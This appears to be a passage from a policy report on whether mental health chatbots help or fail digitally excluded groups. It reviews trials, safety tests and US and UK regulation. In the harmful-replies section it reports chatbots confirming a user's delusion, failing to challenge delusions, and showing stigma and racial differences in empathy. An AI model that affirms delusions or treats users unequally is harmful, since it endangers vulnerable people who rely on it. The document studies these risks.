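Checking an answer is hard even for professionals. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), the dataset behind the test, notes that the linguists could use Google Search but did not always fully verify the organisations and laws named in the answers. Someone panicking at night is unlikely to do better. Asking a second chatbot to check is only a partial solution. Gemini evaluated the same answers and found 159 differences in tone and empathy, compared with the linguists' 241. It also reported safety warnings that some answers did not contain.

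The language of a question can also change the judgement in the answer. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) put equivalent questions to GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B in English and Chinese. The Chinese prompts produced more stigmatising attitudes to mental illness, and the language affected how the models classified the severity of depression. A person who speaks only one of the two languages could not notice the difference.

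Chatbot answers are often good. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), human raters gave 4,500 replies from nine models an average of 4.29 out of 5. The best models scored high on safety, but empathy scores were uneven. Generally good answers are harder to judge in one respect, because people who have received many sensible replies have little reason to doubt the next one.

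### Knowing when to seek a person

A clinician on a video call may notice slurred speech, a strange belief, or a frightened glance at somebody off-screen, but a text chatbot receives only the user's words. People who are drunk, confused or psychotic are often the least able to see that they need help, yet chatbot users mostly have to decide for themselves whether to seek it.

Chatbots can recognise some danger from the text. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) sorted more than 2,000 messages into six kinds of mental health crisis and tested the replies of five language models. In the journal version, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) reports that all the models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, relied on formulaic replies and often misjudged the user's situation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports similar results from a separate test of six leading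 models by the company Mpathic. Those models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or built up over a long conversation.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model often failed to acknowledge risk factors users mentioned. Someone who mentions a recent loss or feeling like a burden, and gets no response to it, may conclude that it isn't important.

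Giving users a way to contact a person may not be enough. In Germany and Sweden, users of the Step-by-Step course could message trained helpers who spoke Syrian Arabic, but only 45 of 299 did so in Germany and 8 of 95 in Sweden. Some may not have needed help, and many left the course early. In Lebanon, helpers phoned or messaged users every week, and all 14 users interviewed thought the course wouldn't work properly without the helpers. The helpers noticed that people who chose messages became less responsive than people who chose calls.

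### Which barriers carry over

The table compares a chatbot with a video appointment.

| Skill | Change | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the service | Shrinks | Carries over for purpose-built chatbots, which people have to hear about |
| Signing in | Shrinks | Carries over where the chatbot needs an account |
| Expressing a problem | Carries over | Shrinks for people who write easily but share no language with a clinician |
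| Understanding the reply | Shrinks in English and probably in written Arabic | Carries over in Pashto, Sorani and probably Tigrinya |
| Judging the answer | New | Smaller where a clinician reviews the conversation |
| Knowing when to seek a person | New | Smaller where a person regularly gets in touch |

The carry-over view is therefore strongest on language and literacy, and weakest on getting connected. An older English speaker who already sends messages could probably manage a chatbot more easily than a video call, and would mainly face the new risks of judging its answers. A refugee who speaks Tigrinya and reads little would face a barrier as soon as she tried to describe what was wrong.

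The two new barriers affect educated users too, but they matter most for people who have no clinician, friend or relative to show an answer to. Better models and lessons in digital skills could help people judge answers. Lessons won't help someone who is too ill to realise that she is in danger, so the safeguard has to be another person or a chatbot that reliably detects the signs.

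## Whether chatbots help the groups that were left out

Randomised trials suggest that chatbots relieve depression slightly over a few weeks, and probably do less for anxiety. But many of the trials recruited students and younger adults who own a smartphone, so the results may not apply to homeless people, refugees or older people.

### The average benefit

Chatbot trials usually report an effect size, which is the difference in average scores between the chatbot and comparison groups, relative to how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

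Tieu and colleagues found 14 reviews of chatbots as a mental health treatment, covering 107 separate studies. Most of the reviews reported short-term relief from depression. The review with the most studies (32) found an effect size of 0.29 for both depression and general anxiety, and no significant long-term effect. The reviews disagreed about anxiety, sometimes even when they drew on many of the same trials. Tieu and colleagues consider the evidence on symptoms still inconclusive.

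Many of the chatbots were compared with alternatives that were easy to beat. Tieu and colleagues counted 57 comparisons with a waiting list or no treatment, 50 with information such as a book, and only 13 with traditional therapy. People given a chatbot get some attention and may expect to get better, which can improve their scores by itself, while people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Many of the studies were also short. Of the 122 durations that fit the review's categories, 81 were four weeks or less and ten were more than 12 weeks, though some studies were counted more than once.

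Chatbots that run on language models do not clearly work better than scripted ones. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an analysis that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The effect size for depression was 0.21, which means a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 56% chance of ending up less depressed than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. When the researchers recalculated the result with a more cautious method, the margin of error included no effect. They found no significant effect on anxiety, and rated 14 of the 20 trials as having a high risk of bias.

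Yesil argues that health systems may pay more for a language model when a simpler program works as well. One review covered by Tieu and colleagues fits this argument, since it found a small but significant effect on depression for scripted chatbots and no significant effect for AI ones. But it included only six AI trials, and its estimate for them was very imprecise. If Yesil is right, someone with an old phone may lose little by getting a scripted program over text messages.

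### The Therabot trial

The most impressive result for a single chatbot comes from a trial of Therabot, a language-model chatbot from Dartmouth College. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, through national advertising on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and 104 to a waiting list.

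In National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Robert Meadows describes the results for the chatbot Therabot. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot users improved by an average of 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for people on the waiting list. After eight weeks the figures were 7.9 and 4.2. At four weeks, the effects on anxiety and worries about weight were large, with effect sizes just over 0.8. Participants sent an average of 260 messages and described a bond with the chatbot similar to the one outpatients report with a therapist.

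Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. This is their total change since the start, not just the part the chatbot caused. People on the waiting list improved about two-fifths as much in four weeks without it. The difference between the groups, about 3.5 points, is still worthwhile, but it is smaller than the five-point drop researchers usually treat as meaningful for one patient.

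Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations with users. Golden and Aboujaoude describe clinicians checking each message before it reached a participant, but according to Meadows, staff read the replies after Therabot had sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. The trial therefore tested a chatbot combined with human monitoring. Dartmouth reports that the researchers warn that generative AI without clinician oversight can become dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

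About 60% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among American adults generally. Just over half were non-Hispanic White, and 59.5% were women. The researchers acknowledge that the trial may have attracted younger people who like technology and are open to AI. Meadows criticises them for paying little attention to social class, since participants' education suggests that many were better off than average.

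Only about 27% of the trial's participants were already in treatment, so most of those who benefited probably had no therapist at the time. This gives some support to the view that chatbots reach people without care. But some of these participants, such as graduates who answered an advert on Instagram, may have been able to get a therapist. The trial also recruited for only three kinds of problem, so its results do not show whether a chatbot can help treat psychosis or bipolar disorder. Patients with psychosis were among those most likely to be offline in the East London survey.

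### A year-long trial with parents from ethnic minorities

The most recent large trial comes closer to studying the people whom telemental health missed. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on Rosie, a generative AI chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and babies. Its developers worked with the communities they wanted to reach. The trial recruited 400 people from American ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Of the participants, 47% were Black, 20% Asian and 16% Hispanic. Half got Rosie, and half got a monthly children's book.

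After 12 months, the two groups had almost the same depression and anxiety scores. The margin of error rules out an average benefit of more than about one point on the 27-point depression scale. Rosie users also made about as many emergency department visits as the other group and slept about as long.

The Rosie trial doesn't show that a chatbot would fail to help a depressed mother, because few of the participants were depressed. The median depression score at the start was 3, which left little room for improvement. The comparison group could also contact the study staff, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups, according to the trial's report. Unlike Therabot, Rosie was designed to answer questions, not to give therapy.

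| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders | 400 pregnant people and new parents from ethnic minorities, mostly with few symptoms |
| Comparison | Waiting list | Monthly children's book and optional contact with staff |
| Follow-up | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| Difference in depression score at the end | 3.7 points better | 0.2 points better, which could be due to chance |

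Ordinary use of Rosie is hard to judge from its trial because the researchers paid participants 50 cents a question, up to $45. Almost everyone given the chatbot asked it at least one question. People who used Rosie more had higher anxiety scores, which might only mean that anxious parents ask more questions. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those given Rosie also reported 40% more pregnancy complications than those without it. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have made them more aware of symptoms, or that the result arose by chance.

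Only English speakers could join that study. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes a separate three-month pilot with 30 women. The women also had low depression and anxiety scores at the start, and with 15 in each group the pilot was far too small to detect a modest benefit.

In 2020, a Philadelphia hospital tested another program, which ran by text message, so patients didn't need a smartphone. Gallagher reports that 290 patients used it after uncomplicated births. Its answers were accurate 77% of the time, and accuracy did not differ by race or insurance. Black patients were more likely than White patients to recommend it. This is a rare sign that a chatbot can serve patients equally well, but the hospital did not measure mental health.

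### Students, smartphones and English

Many chatbot trials have taken place at universities. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes the first trial of Woebot, in which college students used the chatbot for two weeks. They became less depressed, but not less anxious, than students who received only information. The effect on depression was moderate, at about 0.44.

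ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that, in a trial published in April 2026, distressed university students who used a chatbot for 12 weeks ended up less anxious than students in face-to-face group therapy. Group therapy is a harder comparison than a waiting list, so the result weakens the claim that a chatbot is always the lesser service. But students read and type all day, and the result may not apply to people who find either difficult. The researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, think the program is best suited to early help or to use alongside other treatment.

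Trials outside universities also have entry requirements that exclude some people in these groups. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared a version of Woebot containing generative AI with the scripted one, and its 160 participants had to own a smartphone and be able to read. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a purpose-built chatbot with ChatGPT and with no chatbot over three weeks. They recruited 185 English-speaking adults online, so people who could not get online could not have joined.

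Only two of the 14 reviews covered by Tieu and colleagues reported any participants over 50. One review compared young, middle and old age groups, although everyone in it was under 50. The table of participants lists age, sex and symptom severity, but not income, housing or language. Studies from North America appear 55 times in the reviews, and studies from Africa twice. Tieu and colleagues suggest that chatbots could help homeless people because many have phones, but they cite no trial in which a chatbot relieved homeless people's symptoms.

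*Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, a British briefing published by the Centre for Mental Health in November 2026, finds established evidence for digital tools that people use alongside human support. In those cases, a clinician or support worker has already identified what the person needs. The briefing calls for urgent research on general-purpose chatbots and smartphone apps, the tools that someone without a clinician is most likely to find.

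### Programmes for refugees

The World Health Organization's Step-by-Step course has stronger evidence among refugees than any AI chatbot. A randomised trial published in 2022 found that the course relieved depression in Syrian refugees in Lebanon more than basic information and a referral did. But Step-by-Step follows a fixed story, and trained helpers contacted its users every week. The organisation's chatbot for young people in Jordan is also scripted, and helpers phone its users. Good results from these programmes support scripted self-help with contact from a helper, but they don't show that a refugee would improve by talking to ChatGPT alone.

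Step-by-Step also lost most of its users early in the German trial. An average over everyone offered the course can hide both a useful effect on the minority who finish and how little of the course most people complete.

El Hajj, Nsouli and colleagues (2026), in *From promise to practice*, searched for research on conversational AI and mental health in the Middle East and North Africa. They found 98 records and kept 15 studies after screening. The same search without the region found about 7,000 records. They estimate that 80% to 95% of people in the region who need mental health treatment don't get it. They consider the existing programs poorly adapted to Arabic dialects and local ways of describing distress, and think clinicians should supervise the programs.

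El Hajj and colleagues also find that stigma pushes people in the region towards anonymous AI tools, but doubts about privacy and accuracy stop them from trusting the answers. Someone may therefore use a chatbot because no one will know, but not act on its good advice. A trial that recruits people who already like the idea of AI therapy would not detect this problem.

### Why an average benefit may not hold for people outside the trial

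Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial alike, so the difference between them at the end is probably due to the chatbot. But the participants may still differ from people who never joined, and the result applies to those people only if the chatbot works about as well for them.

Suppose a chatbot lowers depression scores by four points in people who read easily and by one point in people who don't. If nine in ten trial participants read easily, the average benefit in the trial would be 3.7 points. In a hostel where only three in ten residents read easily, the average benefit would be 1.9 points. The trial result would be accurate for its participants but about twice the benefit the hostel's residents would get.

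Trials suggest that the effects of chatbots on depression vary widely between settings. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found an average benefit of 0.46. Its prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from a very large benefit (1.50) to a moderate worsening (0.58). A homelessness service that introduced one of these chatbots could not tell from the average where in that range its own results would fall.

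Age may be one reason for the variation. In *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, which covers 15 trials, depressive symptoms fell more in trials with younger participants. Other differences between the trials, such as how severe people's symptoms were, could explain this. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that older people would benefit as much as younger people.

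Trials also give participants support that ordinary users don't get. Therabot's users had daily prompts and staff who read the replies, and Rosie's users were paid. A participant whose phone is stolen in the second week of a trial can probably tell the researchers, but someone who loses her phone while using a free app on her own stops using the app.

Studies could also underestimate how much chatbots help excluded groups. Someone who has no other help might gain more from a chatbot than a participant who was already seeing a therapist, and people in severe distress have more room to improve than Rosie's users did. But a chatbot can't do much about distress that comes from sleeping in a car or waiting for an asylum decision. There is too little evidence to say which effect is stronger.

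A trial would need about 350 homeless people to reliably detect an effect size of 0.3, so it would have to recruit at hostels and day centres in several cities. It would also have to lend phones and replace lost ones, as the Boston text-message trial did. Including a few homeless people in the next general trial would not be enough. If a tenth of the participants in a trial the size of Therabot's were homeless, each group would have about ten, and two of them having a bad week could reverse the result for homeless people.

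### Harmful replies

A chatbot that helps most people a little can seriously harm a few, and those few may be people whom trials rarely include. El Hajj and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which repeatedly confirmed the belief. She recovered after hospital treatment and antipsychotic medication, but the delusions came back when she returned to heavy chatbot use. One case can't show that the chatbot caused the illness. Someone who lives alone and has no clinician would be less likely than she was to reach a hospital.

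In 2025 a Stanford-led team described people with various mental illnesses to several language models and asked, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with them. The models' answers showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and newer and larger models did no better. Some models also failed to question a delusion when a user stated one as fact. People with psychosis are more likely than other patients to be offline, and if models still respond this way, those who do get online may receive worse replies.

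Chatbots' replies can also vary with the user's race. In a 2024 study, American researchers had GPT-4 answer Reddit users' posts about their mental health, and its replies showed less empathy when a post suggested that the writer was Black or Asian. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the difference may be larger or smaller in current models. KFF found that Black adults use AI for mental health more than White adults do, which makes it more important to find out.

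Chatbots' replies about suicide have improved, but they have also become longer. Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, asked general-purpose chatbots about a suicidal friend, because teenagers often present their own troubles as a friend's. In spring 2023 only one of the three chatbots they could access gave 988, the American crisis number, and none asked how immediate the danger was. By summer 2024 the replies were more accurate and fuller. ChatGPT wrote 500 words in response to five prompts in the first round and 2,198 in response to seven in the second. A frightened person who reads slowly might not get to the phone number, and a refugee in Lebanon could not use an American one.

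Newer models still have trouble with long conversations. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, reports that leading models had substantial gaps in safety and consistency in tests, particularly when they had to follow a patient over several exchanges. Mpathic found the same weakness when it tested replies about suicide. People who use a chatbot as their only support are probably more likely to have long conversations with it than people who ask it a single question between therapy sessions.

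Few tests of chatbots have used the circumstances of the groups that were left out. Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, asked eight mental health and social care workers, most of them Irish, to play the part of their clients with Wysa and the companion app Replika in 2023. A social care worker posed as a homeless person with anxiety and depression, and a social worker used a scenario about domestic violence in ethnic minorities. The group found the replies generic, thought some could harm people at risk, and had medium to low trust in both programs. The panel was small and averaged two years' experience, its members' jobs may have affected their opinions, and both programs have changed since. But generic advice is a particular problem for homeless people, who may have no quiet room for a breathing exercise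 and no bed where they can keep a regular bedtime.

Answer quality also depends on the chatbot. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 doctors judged 888 chatbot answers to general medical questions. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers as problematic, compared with 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama. The questions were not about mental health, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. If such differences persist, people who can only use free chatbots or those built into cheap apps may get more bad answers.

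No one knows how common any of these harms are. The same article describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on language-model chatbots and mental health, which listed 22 types of harm. According to the review, it is still unclear how often errors such as invented facts, bias and excessive agreement occur, or how they affect users. Without those rates, a health service can't weigh a small average benefit against a rare disaster. It would need records of serious incidents that include whether the person had a clinician, had a home and shared a language with the chatbot.

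## Whether the chatbot is added to human care or replaces it

Whether a chatbot leaves a group of people better or worse off depends partly on whether they keep their human care when it arrives.

### Counting gains and losses

This formula gives the average gain or loss for a group of people:

net gain = (share who use the chatbot × its benefit to a user) − (share who lose human care × the benefit of that care)

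The people who lose human care include those whose appointments stop and those who would have seen a clinician if the chatbot had not been available.

In this example, everyone in a well-connected group is online, while 19% of a less connected group are offline, the same share as among specialist patients in the East London survey. The other numbers are hypothetical. In both groups, 40% of the people who are online use the chatbot. It improves their scores on a 27-point depression scale by two points, while human care improves scores by four.

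The two-to-one ratio has some basis. *SB 903* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI in therapy, puts the effects of therapy chatbots at about half those of traditional cognitive behavioural therapy. But the committee took this figure from a post on a software company's website, so it is only a rough guide.

| Hypothetical example | Well-connected group | Less connected group |
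|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0% | 19% |
| Use the chatbot | 40% | 32.4% |
| Average change if nobody loses human care | +0.80 points | +0.65 points |
| Average change if 20% of each group lose it | 0 | −0.15 points |
| Average change if 5% of the well-connected and 20% of the less connected lose it | +0.60 points | −0.15 points |

If the service keeps all its human care, both groups gain. People who are offline don't benefit from the chatbot but lose no care, and the gap between the groups grows by 0.15 points.

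If 20% of each group lose human care, people who are online neither gain nor lose on average, while people who are offline lose an average of 0.8 points each. The last row is more likely if better-off patients can pay for a therapist when a service cuts back. The result therefore depends more on whose care the service cuts than on how many people are offline. If the service kept human care for everyone offline and cut it for 20% of the rest, the less connected group would not gain or lose on average either.

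The example probably makes the chatbot look better than it would be in practice. It assumes that online people in the less connected group use the chatbot as much as anyone else and benefit as much, which is doubtful for people who read little or speak a language the chatbot handles badly. It also assumes that offline people are no more likely than others to be in human care, but the offline patients in East London were mostly in specialist care. On the other hand, a chatbot that brings people into therapy would add human care, and the second half of the formula would become a gain.

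### What services have done so far

The self-referral chatbots in NHS Talking Therapies clearly add to human care. As long as services keep other ways to refer, almost no one should lose human care.

The virtual therapists planned for the NHS App could add to human care or replace it. A patient with mild anxiety who uses one while she waits for a human therapist probably benefits, but she may be worse off if using it takes her off the waiting list.

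In the United States, some of the argument is about AI tools that help decide where to send patients for care. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued that AI screening and scheduling tools direct patients to the right care and support a licensed clinician's judgement instead of replacing it. But a screening tool can also send someone with a severe illness to self-help, and the letter gives no figures on how many patients reach a clinician after AI screening.

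California already requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, and to explain how to contact a human. Patients can therefore reach a person, but that person may have no therapy appointment to offer. The rule also doesn't help patients who never got a message because they could not complete the screening.

The committee also cites an evaluation of Wysa among health care workers during the pandemic. The evaluation reports that users were three times more likely to complete therapy sessions when they had Wysa's support between sessions. This is encouraging for chatbots that supplement a therapist, but it doesn't show what happens when an employer or insurer offers the chatbot first. Health care workers also have jobs and are usually comfortable with phones, so the result may not apply to people who are digitally excluded.

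### Why KFF's follow-up figure doesn't settle it

KFF's press release *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) describes a poll in which 58% of adults who had used AI for their mental health in the past year did not later follow up with a mental health professional. Texas 2036, a policy organisation, took the poll as a sign that people may be using AI as a substitute for the doctor.

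The figure can't show this, because nobody knows what the 58% would have done without AI. Some had only looked up a symptom and didn't need a professional. Others needed one but couldn't have afforded the appointment. The 42% is also hard to interpret, because it may include people who already had a therapist and would have seen them anyway.

In KFF's survey, 7 percent of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to seek professional mental health care, which is more than two-fifths of those who had used it for mental health. KFF did not ask whether the AI's answers led them to a therapist or kept them away.

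KFF reports that 16% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health and then not followed up, more than twice the share among people aged 50 or over. This difference seems to come mainly from how many people in each age group use AI for mental health. Among adults under 30, 28% had done so, which means about 57% of these users did not follow up, almost the same share as among users of all ages.

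The result comes from 234 people and has a margin of error of eight points, so the true follow-up rate could be from about a third to a half. Only 1% of the people in KFF's poll never went online, so the poll can hardly detect the loss that the formula assigns to offline patients. Someone whose clinic closed its phone line, and who has no way to use the chatbot, would not be counted in either the 42% or the 58%, because both figures cover only AI users.

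To detect replacement, a survey would have to ask people whether they had a clinician or a place on a waiting list before they started using the chatbot, and whether they still do. It would also have to ask who ended the care, because choosing to stop therapy is different from being discharged.

### The closure of Woebot

Chatbot support can disappear too. Woebot's consumer app served roughly 1.5 million people before it closed in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee attributes the closure to growing competition from language models such as ChatGPT and to the rules for getting marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

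Someone at ease with apps could have moved to ChatGPT the same day, exchanging scripted replies for replies that no one checks in advance. Someone who had needed help to install Woebot and learn to use it might have stopped. The committee has no figures on what Woebot's users did next.

People generally downloaded Woebot themselves, so most of them probably lost only the app. The damage would be greater if a health service had cut human care because a company's chatbot was available. In the example above, if 20% of each group had lost human care and the chatbot then closed, both groups would end up 0.8 points worse off than at the start. Hiring therapists again would take far longer than closing the app did. A service that relies on a chatbot could reduce the risk by requiring long notice of closure and keeping enough staff to take patients back.

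### American limits on AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes. They may not let it:

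- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes offering emotional support
- produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, support from people with experience of mental illness, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

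The Act defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting, so a person at home can still tell ChatGPT about her nightmares. The title of Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* (2025) makes the same point. But the rule against AI talking therapeutically with clients has no exception for conversations that a clinician monitors. A clinic that offered its patients a chatbot like Therabot, with staff reading the replies, would apparently break Illinois law, even though this is safer than using ChatGPT alone at home. The Act also doesn't require anyone to provide a therapist.

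Other states have since passed laws of varying strictness. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans as of 10 November. The table adds Utah, which allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. It draws on *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker.

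| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No chatbots programmed to provide mental health care or presented as therapists |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Vermont | June 2026 | No AI delivering mental health services independently |
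| Tennessee | July 2026 | No presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | No therapy unless a licensed professional provides it |
| Colorado | August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on how therapists use AI |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |

The sources disagree about when Rhode Island's law takes effect and about what counts as a ban. Ruder counts Tennessee's law among the seven, but Moen describes it as a single sentence about advertising, so a company can still offer a chatbot for low mood if it doesn't present the chatbot as a qualified professional.

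Nevada's law also bars schools from using AI to do the work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers on pupils' mental health, according to *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026). This directly addresses replacement, since a school short of counsellors might otherwise use a chatbot instead. The law also requires a state agency to publish guidance on finding care, including free crisis services, though the guidance won't help people who have no care available to them.

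New York, by contrast, allows companion chatbots but requires them to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. This connects some users with a human, but only in a crisis, and the earlier tests suggest that chatbots often miss indirect signs of risk.

California nearly joined the stricter states. Its bill, SB 903, would have let psychotherapy providers use AI only for administrative and supporting tasks, and banned AI from screening patients unless a licensed professional reviewed the result. The legislature passed it by 74 votes to 1 and 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Hospitals there can therefore still use AI screening tools within the state's existing rules. One of those rules, passed in 2025, prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care.

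There is no federal law on AI therapy, and federal pressure could still change the state laws. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that a federal order probably contributed to a lawsuit in Colorado, but that by mid-2026 the Commerce Department had not published the evaluation the order required.

### British guidance

In England, the guidance protects access to care rather than the therapist's role. NHS England has instructed that non-digital care remain available, and a 2021 independent report by Laura Wade-Gery, cited by Good Things Foundation, recommended that new models of care include a choice between remote and face-to-face appointments.

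A service that followed such guidance could not make an app the only way to reach it. But the guidance is not law, and Good Things Foundation notes that the main equality legislation doesn't explicitly require services to consider digital access. Because the guidance is about how patients reach a service, a service could keep its phone line open and still offer callers only a chatbot.

In a briefing of 25 November 2026, the Centre for Mental Health warns against drifting into a "digital by default" mental health system and wants human relationships to remain central. It asks the government to regulate general-purpose AI with clear safety standards and to give the public accessible guidance on the risks. The government is preparing a mental health strategy covering all its departments, which would be the obvious place to say whether patients can refuse a chatbot and still see a person.

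### Who gains from limits

The equity argument for limits is that without them, cheap chatbots will become the standard care for people who can't pay for anything else. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, state representative Nabeela Syed accused companies of "shaving down healthcare expenses" by passing complex care to unlicensed or non-human providers. A ban removes the cheaper option, which may push a service or insurer to pay for a human provider. The California Pan-Ethnic Health Network supported California's bill, as did professional bodies.

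Those professional bodies also have an interest of their own. One of the bill's sponsors was a health workers' union, and one of the law's aims is to protect providers' jobs, according to a state press release quoted in MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). Protecting clinicians' jobs protects the patients who already see them, but it does much less for people who never had an appointment.

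The argument against limits is that a ban does little harm to someone with a therapist but may remove the only support that someone else has. Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers such as cost, stigma or a shortage of services, according to research that the California committee cites. Uninsured Americans use AI for mental health about twice as much as insured Americans do, so they would have more to lose if a ban reached the chatbots they use. They can still use ChatGPT, so the main effect of a ban may be to steer them away from products designed for mental health.

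Under the formula, the effect of a ban depends on whether the chatbot has replaced human care and, if so, whether the ban restores that care. If a ban stopped everyone in the example from using the chatbot and the service had not cut any human care, the less connected group would lose its 0.65-point gain. If the service had cut care for 20%, the ban would help only if it also brought the care back. Otherwise, the group would fall from 0.15 points below its starting position to 0.8 points below.

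Limits on chatbots are therefore most useful to people who already have a clinician, such as the psychosis patients in East London who see a nurse. For them, the important rule is that a service may not replace the nurse with a program. The case for a ban is much weaker for an uninsured person in a state with few therapists, unless the state also pays for more care. A law could distinguish between these two groups by forbidding services to withdraw human care when they introduce a chatbot, while allowing chatbots that a clinician supervises, but Illinois's Act does neither.

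### Keeping another way in

Services could keep other routes into care open in several ways, but Good Things Foundation acknowledges that the evidence on solutions to digital exclusion is scarcer and less robust than the evidence on its causes. Many of the foundation's own suggestions come from charities' experience.

A phone line is the simplest option, and closing one would probably hurt older people most. A phone line keeps people in contact but doesn't guarantee that the treatment works, and among the English nurses' patients, those treated only by phone dropped out most often, whatever the reason. A service that keeps its phone line would do well to offer callers in-person appointments too.

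Walk-in places can help people who have no phone or no privacy at home. The best evidence is the Hungarian pilot of online doctor's appointments in homeless shelters, where attendance was high. This might also work for therapy, but the pilot was small and did not test therapy.

Device loans with personal support have been studied in more detail. *Impact of Digital Inclusion Initiative to Facilitate Access to Mental Health Services* (Oliver, Chandler and Gillard, 2024) describes a scheme that Camden and Islington NHS Foundation Trust in London started in October 2021 for people who already used its mental health services and lacked a device, a connection or digital skills. The trust bought 185 tablets and provided portable routers and SIM cards with free data. A digital inclusion officer, who worked two days a week, assessed people's needs, met them at home or at the trust, and referred some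 to a charity whose volunteers taught digital skills.

By June 2022, staff had referred 106 people, of whom 83 took part in the first assessment. Their average age was 52, and 53% rated their digital skills as poor. Nearly all (94%) needed a device, 69% needed help with skills and 37% needed a device, a connection and help.

Oliver and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 83. Ten said the scheme had improved their wellbeing, and four had used the trust's services as a direct result. One had felt uncomfortable in group therapy until the tablet let them join from a private room. All 12 were positive about the officer, and more of them turned to the officer than to the charity's volunteers for further help. One person found the volunteer's phone session helpful but too short to take everything in.

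The tablet and the officer weren't enough for everyone. Ten of the 12 participants remained unsure about using the technology, seven said they needed more support, and two never used their tablet. Two had trouble with reading and writing, which would also make a text chatbot hard to use. When the only officer was on leave, one participant had to wait to join an online course. The officer probably spent less than a day in total on each participant, so unsurprisingly some wanted more.

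The evaluation had no comparison group and the 12 volunteers may have been more satisfied than the rest, so it can't show how much the scheme improved access. But it gives a reason to keep in-person care even for people who can get online. One participant with agoraphobia preferred to attend appointments in person, saying "it's important for me to still do that otherwise I won't go out". A chatbot always available at home could make it easier to avoid going out.

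The officer was a staff member, not someone who had been through the same difficulties. A trial could compare help from staff with the peer training that homeless veterans asked for.

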